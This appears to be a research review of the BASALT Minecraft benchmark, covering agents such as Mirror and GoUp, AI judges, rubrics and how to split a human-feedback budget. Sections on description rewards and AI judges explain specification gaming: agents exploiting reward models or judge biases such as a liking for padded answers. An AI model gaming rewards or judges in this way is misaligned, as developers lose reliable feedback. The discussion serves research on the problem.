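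Even so, a short description gives the agent a lot of information. Suppose 10 out of every 1,000 things an agent might do in five minutes involve making a waterfall. The words "make a waterfall" rule out the other 990, which narrows the options a hundredfold. A comparison between two attempts has two possible answers, so it can at best halve the options, and matching the description would take at least seven comparisons. But the description doesn't rank the ten attempts that remain. Adding "beautiful" helps only if the agent already knows what people find beautiful.

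### The caption prompt

The organisers expected language to do more in future. Shah and colleagues hoped for agents that could carry out arbitrary spoken or written requests on public Minecraft servers while respecting the customs of the other players. When they announced the benchmark in 2021, they sketched one way to get there:

1. Collect YouTube videos with their automatic captions, and train a model to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the captions.
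2. Train a policy to take actions that lead to the predicted frames.
3. For each task, write a "caption prompt" that makes the model predict somebody doing that task.

For the waterfall task, the prompt might be what a YouTuber would say at the start of a video about making one. The model would then predict frames in which a player climbs a hill and takes out a bucket, and the policy would try to reproduce them.

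In the online discussion of *BASALT*, Shah said this approach would probably need a lot of computing power, and he expected it to be a single large project rather than something many researchers would try. The contest rules also made it harder. In 2022, AIcrowd let teams use MineDojo, a public collection of Minecraft data that includes narrated videos, but only within the 30 MB upload limit. The organisers' own 361 hours of recordings take up 651 GB, so 30 MB holds about one minute of video at that quality.

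Ryu and colleagues' Mirror comes close to the sketch, with a video model and a separate network that chooses actions. The video model has 14 billion parameters and learned about Minecraft from 2,946 hours of play. A small vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, wrote the captions.

Ryu and colleagues tested the system on ten short tasks in two unfamiliar worlds, specifying each task only with a text prompt. It succeeded in 64 per cent of attempts when the action network had learned from the agent's own play, and in 71 per cent when it had learned from human actions. A cloned policy that also took text as input succeeded in 3 per cent. The first version of Mirror chopped down a tree in every attempt, but it mined stone in only 10 per cent and never lit up a cave.

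These results support the idea behind the caption prompt, but only for simple requests. Ryu and colleagues chose goals like "dig into the ground" because the automatic captions were too basic for complex instructions. For the BASALT tasks, they fine-tuned the video model on the human demonstrations, so Mirror's waterfalls don't show that a description alone is enough.

### Agents that follow instructions

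Most instruction-following agents in Minecraft learn by behavioural cloning, except that the policy receives a goal as well as what it has seen. Recordings in which every stretch of play comes with a suitable goal are hard to find. STEVE-1, an agent from 2023, avoids this problem by using MineCLIP, a network that converts video clips and sentences into lists of numbers, so that a clip and a fitting description have similar lists. During training, the goal is the MineCLIP list for what the player did a little later, so nobody has to write a description. Another network then converts a user's sentence into a list of the same kind.

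Li, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Optimus-2*, generated their recordings instead. They gave existing agents clear instructions and kept the attempts that succeeded reasonably quickly, which produced 25,000 videos of eight basic tasks. A multimodal language model splits a request such as "I need a wooden pickaxe" into five steps, starting with chopping a tree, and a second such model, trained on the videos, carries out each step. On collecting stone, this second model scored 25.7 on average and STEVE-1 scored 3.2. GROOT, an agent that takes a video clip as its goal instead of a sentence, scored 19.0 and beat STEVE-1 on all four basic tasks in the comparison. For STEVE-1's generation of agents, video clips may therefore have worked better than written instructions, although GROOT and STEVE-1 also differ in other ways.

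JARVIS-VLA and OpenHA are vision-language-action models. Each starts as a model that already handles text and images, then learns to output key presses and mouse movements in much the same way as it outputs words. *GROW* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds reinforcement learning to this type of agent. For each instruction, several copies of the agent try the task in parallel, and a program checks the game's state to see whether each succeeded. Every step of a successful attempt earns credit, with less for earlier steps (0.37 for a step taken 200 steps before the end, and 1 for the last). Training then makes actions with above-average credit more likely.

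The table shows average success rates on more than 800 tasks.

| Agent | Finding and mining blocks | Crafting and smelting | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1 | 8.0% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| JARVIS-VLA | 30.0% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| GROW | 59.6% | 68.4% | 49.0% |

Wu and colleagues used only eight tasks for the reinforcement learning, so much of what the agent learned must have carried over to other instructions. But a program can check whether the agent has carried out any of these instructions, such as "kill zombie" or "mine gold ore". Li and colleagues' filter for successful recordings also needs some way to recognise success. Neither method applies directly to a task like making a beautiful waterfall. In Ryu and colleagues' tests, STEVE-1, JARVIS-VLA and OpenHA completed none of the BASALT tasks except finding a cave.

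Requiring agents to follow instructions would at least have prevented the hand-written plans that won the contest. The critic who wanted unannounced tasks remarked in the *BASALT* discussion that the lax rules wouldn't matter if agents had to follow arbitrary instructions in natural language.

### What the judges wrote

The largest body of language from BASALT came from its judges. Each of the 3,049 valid comparisons in Milani and colleagues' dataset includes a written reason for the verdict. These reasons total 114,070 words, or about 37 per comparison.

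| Task | Words | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 27,948 | 79% | 14% | 7% |
| Waterfall | 26,437 | 76% | 7% | 17% |
| Animal pen | 32,768 | 57% | 11% | 32% |
| House | 26,917 | 63% | 9% | 28% |

The last three columns come from an automatic analysis of the tone of the judges' reasons. Judges wrote more negatively about pens and houses, the two harder tasks. But tone is a poor guide to which program was better. In comparisons involving the random agent, 63 per cent of the reasons were positive, compared with 66 per cent for UniTeam, which came second. Only the human players stood out, at 92 per cent. One likely cause is that the form asked judges to justify their choice of winner, so they could praise the better of two bad attempts.

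A system that learns from these texts would therefore have to use their content. If a judge complained that the loser photographed its waterfall from too close, for example, a reward model could learn from that complaint which difference mattered. A developer could also turn the most common complaints into a list of criteria. So far, the reasons have been useful mainly for catching careless judges, and Milani and colleagues recommend asking for them in future contests.

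The dataset could also help to build an automatic judge. Milani and colleagues suggest using one for quick feedback during development, which BASALT's teams badly lacked, but they still require human judges for the final evaluation. Researchers could test the automatic judge by hiding the human verdicts and checking how many it reproduces. They would need to compare its score with that of a program that always answers "draw", which would match 37 per cent of all the human verdicts and 44 per cent of those about pens.

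### Turning a description into a reward

MineCLIP can also be used as a reward model. It learned from narrated YouTube videos, about 20 billion frames by Li and colleagues' count, by pulling the codes of matching clips and texts together and pushing the others apart. If $f(v)$ is the code of a clip $v$ and $h(d)$ the code of a description $d$, the agent's reward is their similarity,

$$r(v, d) = \frac{f(v) \cdot h(d)}{\lVert f(v) \rVert\, \lVert h(d) \rVert}.$$

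A user can write a new description in seconds and get a new reward function. But the score measures how well a clip matches the words, not whether the agent did what the user wanted. A clip of a natural waterfall may match "a beautiful waterfall" as well as a clip of one the agent built, so an agent could collect the reward by walking up to a natural waterfall and staying there. AIcrowd pointed out a similar problem with the cloned baseline, which had no memory and so could hardly tell its own waterfall from a natural one.

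A more capable vision-language model can watch the whole attempt and check whether the agent emptied its bucket. It can also judge which of two attempts better fits the description, and those judgements can train a reward model as human preferences do. Developers of language models already do this with text. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a language model chose which of two answers better fitted a written principle, and those choices replaced human judgements about harmfulness.

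### Rubrics

A rubric splits the description into criteria that an AI judge can check one by one. Since 2025, developers have used rubrics to train language models on questions that have no single correct answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a separate rubric for each question, guided by a reference answer. In the simplest version, the judge marks each criterion $j$ as met ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$), and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

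$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The best version scored roughly 30 per cent higher on a set of medical questions than a model trained on a single overall rating from an AI judge. But the medical test also uses rubrics and an AI judge, so the result doesn't directly show that people would prefer the answers.

The judges' form for the waterfall task could easily become a rubric. Suppose making a waterfall has a weight of 4, and ending the video in front of one, choosing a good location and taking a good picture have a weight of 2 each. An agent that builds a waterfall in a poor location and takes a bad picture of it scores 0.6 out of 1. So does an agent that takes a good picture of a natural waterfall in a good location, although it hasn't done the task. The developer can fix this by making the first criterion compulsory, but a written reward function needs the same kind of patching.

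A rubric still has an advantage over such a function. The developer can write "good location" and leave the judge to interpret it, whereas a program needs a definition in pixels. The description still has gaps, but a model trained on a great deal of human writing and pictures now fills them. Researchers can measure how well it does this.

### Do AI judges agree with people?

On text, AI judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the verdicts of GPT-4, now long outdated, with those of human experts on open-ended questions. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85 per cent of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81 per cent. With ties included, the figures fell to 66 and 63 per cent. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), the medical test mentioned above, contains 48,562 criteria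 that 262 doctors helped to write. Its AI judge scored 0.71 for agreement with doctors on whether answers met the criteria, where 1 is perfect, and did better than the average doctor in five of seven subject areas.

These figures are encouraging, but they come from text. An AI judge for BASALT has to follow minutes of video and notice details such as a trampled farm at the edge of the picture. The drop when ties are included also matters because many BASALT matches ended in a draw.

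High agreement also doesn't make a judge safe to train on. An agent might make a proper waterfall in 1 per cent of its attempts, and an AI judge might recognise every success but wrongly accept 1 per cent of the failures. The judge would be right 99 per cent of the time, but out of 10,000 attempts it would accept 100 real waterfalls and 99 false ones, so about half of the rewards would go to failures. If the false ones are easier to produce, training will favour them, and the judge's accuracy will fall as they become more common. This is specification gaming again, except that the agent exploits the judge's mistakes instead of the programmer's.

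Zheng and colleagues found that AI judges make mistakes an agent could exploit in this way. The judges tended to prefer longer answers, and some favoured whichever answer came first. When the researchers padded answers with reworded repeats of their own points, two of the judges preferred the padded versions 91 per cent of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 9 per cent of the time.

That last result supports one reply to the objection, that better judges are harder to fool. This reply is incomplete because the agents that try to fool them are improving too. A second reply is that developers can counter a trick by swapping the order of the answers, using several different judges, or rewriting the rubric, but this works only if somebody discovers the trick.

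The most practical reply is to keep people involved and choose which attempts they review. In the example above, a person who reviews 100 attempts at random will find about one false acceptance, while a person who reviews 100 attempts that the judge accepted will find about 50. Reviewing accepted attempts lets people correct the judge before the agent has learned much from the judge's mistakes, and it takes far less time than judging every attempt themselves.

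## How close have agents come to people on these tasks?

In 2022 the best agent, GoUp's, got a little over halfway from random play to expert human play. It averaged 0.73 across the four tasks, while the two people who played for reference averaged 2.43 and 2.17. The behavioural cloning baseline averaged −0.32 and an agent that acted at random averaged −1.35. No entry reached the human level required for the organisers' $100,000 prize. By October 2026 a learned agent could enter caves almost as reliably as people and complete roughly four waterfalls in ten, but it couldn't finish an animal pen or a house.

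### The distance in 2022

The gap between agents and people varied a lot by task. The task scores that Milani and colleagues published can be rescaled so that the random agent is at 0 per cent and the average of the two people is at 100 per cent. On that scale, GoUp scored 72 per cent for waterfalls, 65 per cent for houses and 39 per cent for pens. UniTeam did best on caves, at 59 per cent. These percentages reflect judges' preferences and don't measure how good an agent's work is as a fraction of a person's.

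The human reference is demanding because both players were experts who had co-authored the BEDD dataset and knew exactly what the tasks called for. Their scores still differed by 0.58 on caves and 0.48 on waterfalls, though by only 0.06 on pens and houses. GoUp scored 0.73 below the weaker player on waterfalls, not much more than the difference between the two people, and 2.18 below on pens.

### Where the judges found fault

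The judges also answered more specific questions, which can show what an agent did wrong in a way an overall score can't. In BEDD, Milani and colleagues use these answers to compare GoUp, UniTeam, the cloned baseline, the random agent and the two people. The analysis uses 394 comparisons, or six to seven for each pair of players on each task, so only large differences mean much. No program beat the people on any question.

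On the waterfall task, GoUp came close to people only in how often it created a waterfall. It chose worse places, took worse pictures, moved less efficiently, seemed less human and was worse at ending the video in view of the waterfall.

On the cave task, the form distinguished between searching unknown ground, heading for places likely to have caves, noticing a cave in view and realising that the search was over. GoUp was reasonably good at reaching promising areas but struggled to find caves, and Milani and colleagues suspect that its cave detector was the cause. An overall verdict would not have separated this problem from searching in the wrong places, which needs a different fix.

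Judges compared houses on location, building materials, stray blocks, style and looks. One judge wrote that the better player had managed to build a house but used the wrong type of block. A good result on the question about harm to the village can be misleading. Milani and colleagues expect the random agent to do well on that question and badly on the other questions, presumably because an agent that builds nothing also damages little.

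The cloned baseline's limited memory was part of its trouble. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* attributes the agent's difficulties with waterfalls, pens and houses to the short stretch of past frames it could take into account, which kept it from carrying out long plans. For example, an agent that loses track of where it started a fence will have trouble closing the pen.

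### How Mirror teaches itself the controls

The strongest learned agent tested on the four tasks since then is Mirror, which Ryu and colleagues presented in October 2026. Its video network, or planner, looks 1.6 seconds ahead, and its action model works out the key presses and mouse movements to match. At each step,

$$\hat o_{t+1} \sim p_{\text{plan}}(\cdot \mid o_{\le t}), \qquad a_t \sim p_{\text{act}}(\cdot \mid o_{\le t}, \hat o_{t+1}),$$

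where $o_{\le t}$ stands for the frames up to now, $\hat o_{t+1}$ for what the planner predicts will come next, and $a_t$ for the action.

The planner contains all the information about the task. Ryu and colleagues trained it on contractors' general play and then fine-tuned it for each task on the BASALT recordings, using only the pictures. So for the waterfall task, it predicts what a player would see while climbing, pouring, backing away and turning round. Pressing Escape, which ends the attempt, does not show in the recordings, so the researchers trained the planner to predict a grey screen at the moment players pressed it.

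The action model starts without any knowledge of which key does what. It learns by repeating four steps:

1. The planner predicts the next frames from the current view.
2. The action model guesses the actions that would produce them, and the computer adds some random key presses and mouse movements.
3. The agent carries out the actions, and the computer records the frames that follow.
4. The action model trains to predict the actions from the frames that really followed, which may differ from the planned ones.

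The last step makes failed attempts useful. Suppose the planner predicts water running over a ledge, but the agent moves left instead. The move doesn't help make the waterfall, but it is a correct example of how the view changes when the agent presses that key. From the new position, the planner predicts pouring again. This keeps the agent near the ledge until a random key press empties the bucket. The action model then has its first example of pouring and becomes more likely to pour the next time the planner predicts it.

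In the notation above, training minimises $-\log p_{\text{act}}(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, o_{t+1})$, using the real next frame instead of the predicted one. Behavioural cloning uses the same kind of loss, but here the actions come from the agent's own play, so nobody has to record what a human player pressed. Nobody has to write a reward either.

Random play without a planner would seldom put the agent where it could learn from a lucky button press. The agent chooses among more than 4,000 button combinations twenty times a second, and it would first have to reach a ledge with the bucket in its hand. The added noise still matters, because an action model trained only on its own guesses would end up repeating one action regardless of its input. Ryu and colleagues also made the random presses last, since people usually hold a key down for many frames.

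Mirror overtook the other learned agents after five hours of play, or 360,000 steps, but that figure leaves out most of the resources used. Training the planner on contractors' play took about 4,700 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 cards, while BASALT allowed 96 hours on a single K80, a much older card. The planner also started from a ready-made Nvidia video model. Mirror can learn without rewards and action labels because it uses a great deal of video and computing power.

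### The success rates of 2026

Ryu and colleagues tested Mirror in the test worlds of the 2022 contest and counted how often it completed each task. For the contest entries, they scored the original recordings. The table shows the results, with the agents that learned their behaviour listed above the scripted one.

| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, self-taught | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
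| Mirror, trained on recorded actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloned VPT baseline | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS (2022) | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| STEVE-1 | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GROOT | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JARVIS-VLA | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHA | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VIPER | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp (scripts) | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| People | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

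VIPER, like self-taught Mirror, uses no action labels. It trains an agent by reinforcement learning and rewards the agent for producing views to which a video model assigns high probability.

Of the agents compared with Mirror, the planner and the three learned contest entries were trained on recordings of the task they were tested on. The agents from STEVE-1 to OpenHA were not, and Ryu and colleagues report that they struggled to follow the waterfall instructions. Their scores of zero show that skill at short requests isn't enough to make a waterfall, but they don't show how well these agents would do after training on the same recordings.

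As far as Ryu and colleagues know, Mirror is the first agent to complete the waterfall task through learned behaviour alone. Obsidian, the 2021 runner-up, may be a counterexample, since its makers and the organisers both said it could make waterfalls. However, it played an earlier version of the task with some hand-set help in stopping, and nobody published its success rate. The table also leaves out voggite, which had some help from hand-coded triggers and whose waterfalls judges rated second-best among the 2022 programs.

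Poor control of the keyboard and mouse can't fully explain why Mirror built no pens or houses, because the version trained on human actions also failed. Mirror also had nearly as much video of pens and houses to learn from as of waterfalls, although the pen and house video contains fewer separate attempts.

The planner is more likely to be the problem. It stores only the last 12 seconds of observations, while people take an average of 391 seconds to build a house. An experiment on the diamond task supports this. When Ryu and colleagues replaced the planner with frames from an expert agent playing ahead in a copy of the game, a self-taught action model learned to obtain diamonds. It never did so with the ordinary planner.

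### What eleven worlds can show

Nearly all the rates are multiples of one eleventh, and the paper's appendix confirms that each task had eleven test worlds. BEDD, by Milani and colleagues, also lists eleven, although their retrospective mentions ten. The human rate of 95 per cent fits 21 successes in 22 attempts, and two people would make 22 attempts if each played once in all eleven worlds.

Mirror's 36 per cent success rate represents four waterfalls in eleven worlds. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for its long-run success rate is 11 to 69 per cent. Self-taught Mirror entered a cave in nine of eleven worlds, which gives an interval of 48 to 98 per cent. Even an agent that failed in all eleven worlds could have a true success rate of up to 28 per cent.

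Small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence. Training on recorded actions gained Mirror only one extra cave and one extra waterfall, which could easily be luck, and Mirror beat UniTeam on caves by only two worlds. Four waterfalls against none is better evidence, but if Mirror and a single rival were equally good, Mirror would still get all four successes 4.5 per cent of the time. The evidence that Mirror is better at waterfalls is much stronger when its rivals are combined, because eight other learned agents made none in 88 attempts.

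The definition of success matters as much as the number of worlds. Ryu and colleagues counted a cave attempt as a success once the agent entered a cave or ravine. BASALT also required the agent to end the attempt there, so Mirror's near-human rate covers only the easier half of the task.

For waterfalls, the agent had to place its water and have the waterfall in view in the last frame. If Mirror ran out of time, the researchers counted that as taking the picture. To filter out false alarms, they ignored any grey screen that Mirror predicted before the agent had moved for one second. By contrast, an agent in the 2022 contest that pressed Escape by mistake at the start lost the attempt.

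They give no criteria for a successful pen or house, and they don't name who judged the attempts. These gaps matter less for the zeros than for GoUp's 18 and 91 per cent, because stricter criteria could lower GoUp's rates but not the zeros.

The definition also explains why two evaluations of GoUp's waterfalls seem to conflict. The judges in BEDD found that GoUp created waterfalls nearly as often as people did, but in Ryu and colleagues' 2026 count it succeeded in only 36 per cent of worlds. Creating a waterfall was enough for the judges' first question, while the 2026 count also required the agent to finish facing it. GoUp's program could fail this second requirement by freezing underwater. Mirror could swim out, having learned from players who did.

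### Success against quality

GoUp's houses show that a success rate can differ greatly from a judgement of quality. The table compares GoUp's results with the average of the two people's scores.

| Task | GoUp's success | People's success | GoUp's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 36% | 95% | 0.31 | 2.23 |
| Waterfall | 36% | 100% | 1.21 | 2.18 |
| Animal pen | 18% | 95% | 0.28 | 2.49 |
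| House | 91% | 100% | 1.11 | 2.31 |

GoUp's success rate at building houses was almost as high as people's, since it failed in only one of eleven worlds, but the judges scored its houses 1.20 below the human ones. It failed to make a waterfall in most worlds, yet the judges scored its waterfalls only 0.97 below. Based on the success rates, the gap should be far smaller for houses than for waterfalls. The scores don't show this, although the two gaps aren't exactly comparable because each task has its own scale.

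A success rate doesn't measure whether a finished house stands in an awkward place or clashes with the rest of the village. A player can also win a comparison without finishing the waterfall. One judge in BEDD preferred a player who hadn't completed the task because the other "couldn't even manage to climb the side of a mountain". When the agents being compared are weak, such wins can lift a rating well above what the success rate suggests.

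The same caution applies to Mirror. An agent that emptied its bucket on flat ground and looked at the puddle might well pass the 2026 test for waterfalls. Nobody trained Mirror on the test, so it was never rewarded for doing this, and Ryu and colleagues describe its waterfalls as varied and similar to human ones. But they report no comparisons by human judges, which BEDD's guidelines require for a final evaluation. Mirror and GoUp tie at four waterfalls each, but judges might clearly prefer one of them. Since Mirror imitates where players stood as well as what they built, it could plausibly do better on location and picture, where GoUp was weakest.

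### Could a general-purpose model do better?

Today's leading language models contain a great deal of knowledge about Minecraft, which might help them close the gap with people. The newest evidence comes from other tasks in the game. *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems built on such models in November 2026. The tasks included eight stages of the survival game, which ends with killing a dragon, and 20 player-made maps, such as mazes and obstacle courses. As in BASALT, the agents saw only the screen and used the keyboard and mouse. The game kept running while they computed their next actions.

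A program checked how many milestones each agent reached. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, scoring 30.3 out of 100 on the survival stages and 10.8 on the maps. No agent fully completed any task. Each agent tried each task once, so the exact scores are uncertain, but every task was far from solved.

Not knowing what to do next doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. When Xie and colleagues paused the game while the model was thinking, Claude's score on the survival stages rose only to 38.4. When they instead gave it simple commands, such as one for mining a block, and text about its surroundings, the score rose to 51.2. With both kinds of help, Claude scored 81.0 and completed five of the eight stages. BASALT's rules would forbid the text, because it comes from the game's internal state.

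Mirror's strengths are almost the reverse. It handles the controls well for minutes at a time but needed a hand-written list of stages for the hour-long diamond task. Ryu and colleagues expect a language model to supply the stages instead, and the video planner to carry out each one. This might help with building pens and houses, since the steps are easy to put into words. The planner would still have to learn from people which house suits a village.

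## With ten hours of human time, which feedback should a team collect?

A team that starts a fuzzy task with no data should probably record demonstrations first, then spend most of its remaining time judging the agent's own attempts. Experiments with simulated robots and language models support that order, though nobody has tested it properly on BASALT's tasks. The right split depends mainly on how good the agent already is and how long each piece of feedback takes.

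### What ten hours buys

BASALT allowed ten hours of online feedback across all four tasks. Shah and colleagues said in their proposal that they wanted teams to learn efficiently from people, whereas MineRL Diamond limited how much the agents could play.

The table shows what a team would get if it spent all ten hours on one task, at the average speeds in the dataset that Milani and colleagues released. A comparison here means watching two complete attempts and filling in the judges' form.

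| Task | Demonstrations in ten hours | Comparisons in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cave | 600 | 120 |
| Waterfall | 429 | 122 |
| Animal pen | 303 | 113 |
| House | 92 | 96 |

Across the four tasks, judges spent 273 hours on 3,049 comparisons, or 5.4 minutes each, so a team could collect about 112 comparisons in ten hours. Judging a pair of videos is faster than doing the task only for houses, and only slightly. A player can find five caves in the time a judge needs to compare one pair of cave videos.

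The difference in money is larger. The judging cost nearly $15,000, or just under $5 per valid comparison. At $20 an hour, a contractor's demonstration costs about 33 cents for the cave task and about $2.20 for the house task.

Each verdict also contains little information. With three possible answers (left, right or draw), it can carry at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, and only if all three are equally likely. If judges call a draw with probability $d$ and otherwise favour each side equally often, the maximum is

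$$H = -d\log_2 d - (1-d)\log_2\frac{1-d}{2}.$$

At the 44 per cent draw rate for pens and houses in 2022, a verdict can still carry up to 1.55 bits. At the 80 per cent draw rate of 2021, the limit falls to 0.92 bits, so 112 verdicts would carry about 103 bits at most. A waterfall demonstration contains 1,680 actions and far more bits, but most of those bits describe how the player walks up a hill. Counting bits therefore shows how little information a verdict can carry, but it doesn't show which kind of feedback is more useful.

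The figure of 112 understates the judges' output, because they also answered several narrower questions and gave written reasons. At the same rate, ten hours would produce about 1,020 answers and 4,200 words of explanation. A team that asked only for the overall verdict would get more verdicts, but the dataset doesn't show how many more.

Preparation time would reduce all these numbers. Milani and colleagues describe setting up human evaluations as time-consuming, and the demonstration times cover only recorded play. If a team also counted the half-hour of instruction that each contractor could receive, training four people would use two of its ten hours.

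A team in the 2022 contest also had thousands of demonstrations before it started. Ten more hours of cave recordings would have given it 11 per cent more cave footage, whereas the team would have learned something new about its own agent from its first ten hours of comparisons. Recording demonstrations makes much more sense for a task that nobody has recorded yet.

### The trade-offs

The table lists the main kinds of feedback. Its times for ratings and labels are estimates, and BASALT provides no timings for corrections or stops.

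| Feedback | Time per item | Skill needed | What the agent learns | Can it surpass its teacher? | Common failure | Use on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 to 6.5 minutes | Doing the task | How to act | Seldom, if it only copies | Drifts off course, misses rare actions | General skills such as walking |
| Comparison | 5.4 minutes, or 5 seconds for a short clip | Recognising the better result | Which attempt people prefer | Yes | Both attempts are bad, or the agent exploits the reward model | Little, unless the criteria are shared |
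| Rating | About half a comparison | Keeping to a steady scale | How good an attempt is | Yes | The scale shifts over time | Little |
| Correction | Seconds, plus watching | Spotting a mistake and fixing it | A better path from here | Yes, in principle | Learns the wrong reason for the correction | Some, if it learns the right reason |
| Stop | A moment, plus watching | Spotting trouble | What to avoid | Not from stops alone | Never learns what to do instead | Shared dangers |
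| Image label | About 1 second | Recognising what is in view | What it is looking at | Not from labels alone | A false alarm triggers the wrong step | Good for shared objects, but scripts need rewriting |
| Description | Minutes, once | Putting the goal into words | What counts as the task | Yes | Reads the words too literally | Wide, if the agent understands language |

Comparisons have the best evidence that they can train an agent to outperform its teacher, which comes from Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments. An agent that infers a goal from demonstrations isn't necessarily limited by the demonstrator's skill, but it may treat the demonstrator's mistakes as part of the goal.

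### The same learner with different feedback

Contest results can't show which kind of feedback works best, because the teams also used different learning methods. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* avoids much of this problem. The researchers generated six kinds of feedback for ten simulated robot and driving tasks: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. Each task had 10,000 pieces of each kind. They trained a reward model on each kind and then trained agents on that model's predictions.

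Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons in every part of the test suite that the researchers discuss. Descriptions generally did best, but demonstrations were best on a swimming robot. When the researchers added errors, the reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions.

These results don't translate directly into a plan for ten hours. Each "description" gave a number for a whole group of similar situations, which the researchers calculated by averaging the true reward. A person would have to make thousands of judgments like "standing on a ledge with a full bucket is worth 7". The researchers acknowledge that such feedback would be difficult to collect from people. They also compared equal numbers of items, not equal hours, and their demonstrators were trained programs.

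The reward model's accuracy, meaning how closely its scores matched the true reward, was also a poor guide to how well the agent performed. On a simulated humanoid, the reward model learned from demonstrations matched the true reward poorly, but the agent trained on it came close to expert level. A team should therefore judge feedback by how well the trained agent performs, not by the reward model's accuracy.

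How a team chooses its questions can matter more than which kind of feedback it collects. Larian and colleagues gave a learner the same budget of each kind of feedback, chosen at random, in grid worlds containing lava. Stops worked better than comparisons, although stops are the weakest kind in their theory. People would stop the agent just before it entered lava, which showed the learner exactly what mattered, while the two random trajectories in a comparison rarely differed in whether they touched lava.

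Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous in another. If every hillside in the recordings is snowy, no amount of feedback there can show whether people care about snow. When a program chose informative environments first and informative feedback second, the learned reward worked almost perfectly in ten unseen worlds. The program knew the true reward, which no BASALT team does, but a team can still collect its feedback in varied worlds.

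### A fixed budget for language models

The most direct test of how to divide a feedback budget comes from language models, where a demonstration is a written answer to copy and a preference is a choice between two answers. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) reports more than 1,000 training runs on summarising, helpfulness, following instructions and school mathematics. The runs varied the budget from 100 to 20,000 examples and the share of demonstrations from none to all.

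Below 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone did best. With larger budgets, a mixture of demonstrations and preferences did best, often with about three preferences for each demonstration. The split could matter a lot. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

Leaving out demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The untrained model often answered without showing any steps, and it learned some reasoning from preferences but not the required format. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. Spending less than 10 per cent of the budget on demonstrations first fixed it and raised results on analytical tests by 15 to 20 per cent. The same problem would arise in Minecraft if an agent never emptied its bucket, because a judge would have no waterfalls to compare.

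It would be too hasty to collect only demonstrations just because every number in the ten-hour table is below 1,000. A written answer and 84 seconds of Minecraft are very different examples, and the language models could already write fluently. But the costs also favor demonstrations. Raghavendra and colleagues estimate that a human demonstration costs one to two times as much as a preference, and they found more reason to collect demonstrations when these were much cheaper. For BASALT's caves, demonstrations do take much less human time.

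A follow-up, *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026), suggests that teams needn't find the perfect split. On most tasks, the splits that came within 10 per cent of the best result covered 55 to 75 per cent of the possible range, and this share generally grew as demonstrations became more expensive. The analysis excludes budgets below 5,000 examples because their results were too erratic.

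Wang and colleagues recommend trying five splits between demonstrations and preferences on a small model and using the middle of the range that works. With a 5 per cent tolerance, that choice was good enough for a larger model in 94.3 per cent of cases. This saves computing, but testing both extremes takes a full budget of each kind of feedback, so a team with ten hours would have to collect twenty hours of data.

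### Demonstrations first, then judgements

Demonstrations train the agent until its attempts differ in ways people care about. Judgements can then deal with mistakes that no demonstrator made. The Atari work supports both claims, since demonstrations saved human time and continued feedback kept the agent from exploiting the reward model for long. The language-model studies support only the first, because their preferences mostly came from fixed datasets rather than judgements of the model's latest answers.

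*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the demonstrations to decide what to ask next. Suppose someone teaches a robot arm to carry coffee, always avoiding the laptop but paying little attention to how close the cup comes to a person. The program detects which aspects the demonstrator handled consistently, so it keeps what it learned about the laptop and discards its estimate for the distance to the person. It also assumes that objects irrelevant to the task have no effect.

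It then picks the comparison expected to remove the most uncertainty about the reward weights $w$. If $q$ is the person's answer and $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, the expected gain is

$$I(w;q) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_q\big[H(w \mid q)\big].$$

In the waterfall task, the demonstrations might already show that people like tall waterfalls but leave a 50 per cent chance that they like trees in the picture. Asking a judge to compare a tall waterfall with a low one would then give the team almost no new information. If the judge picks the picture they truly prefer 88 per cent of the time, the team would gain 0.47 bits by instead showing two pictures of the same waterfall, one with trees and one without.

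The program also tells the person which aspect to concentrate on. In simulations with few questions, the corrected starting point improved results by up to 30.8 per cent over ordinary question selection. In a user study, the starting point and the explanations each helped, and using both helped more. But Merker and colleagues assume the program has a list of everything that might matter, and that list is hard to write for a beautiful picture.

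Other evidence suggests that this order shouldn't be treated as a rule. Comparisons alone were enough to train Hopper to do backflips. When demonstrators are very noisy, comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations from the start. KAIROS combined demonstrations with comparisons and didn't beat the behavioral cloning baseline.

Adding more kinds of feedback doesn't reliably help. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, averaging six reward models matched the best single kind of feedback on one running robot but did no better than the average kind on a walking robot. In a smaller early experiment, combining any two kinds other than corrections worked better than using either one alone. Corrections were the weakest kind in that experiment, and including them made the combinations perform worse.

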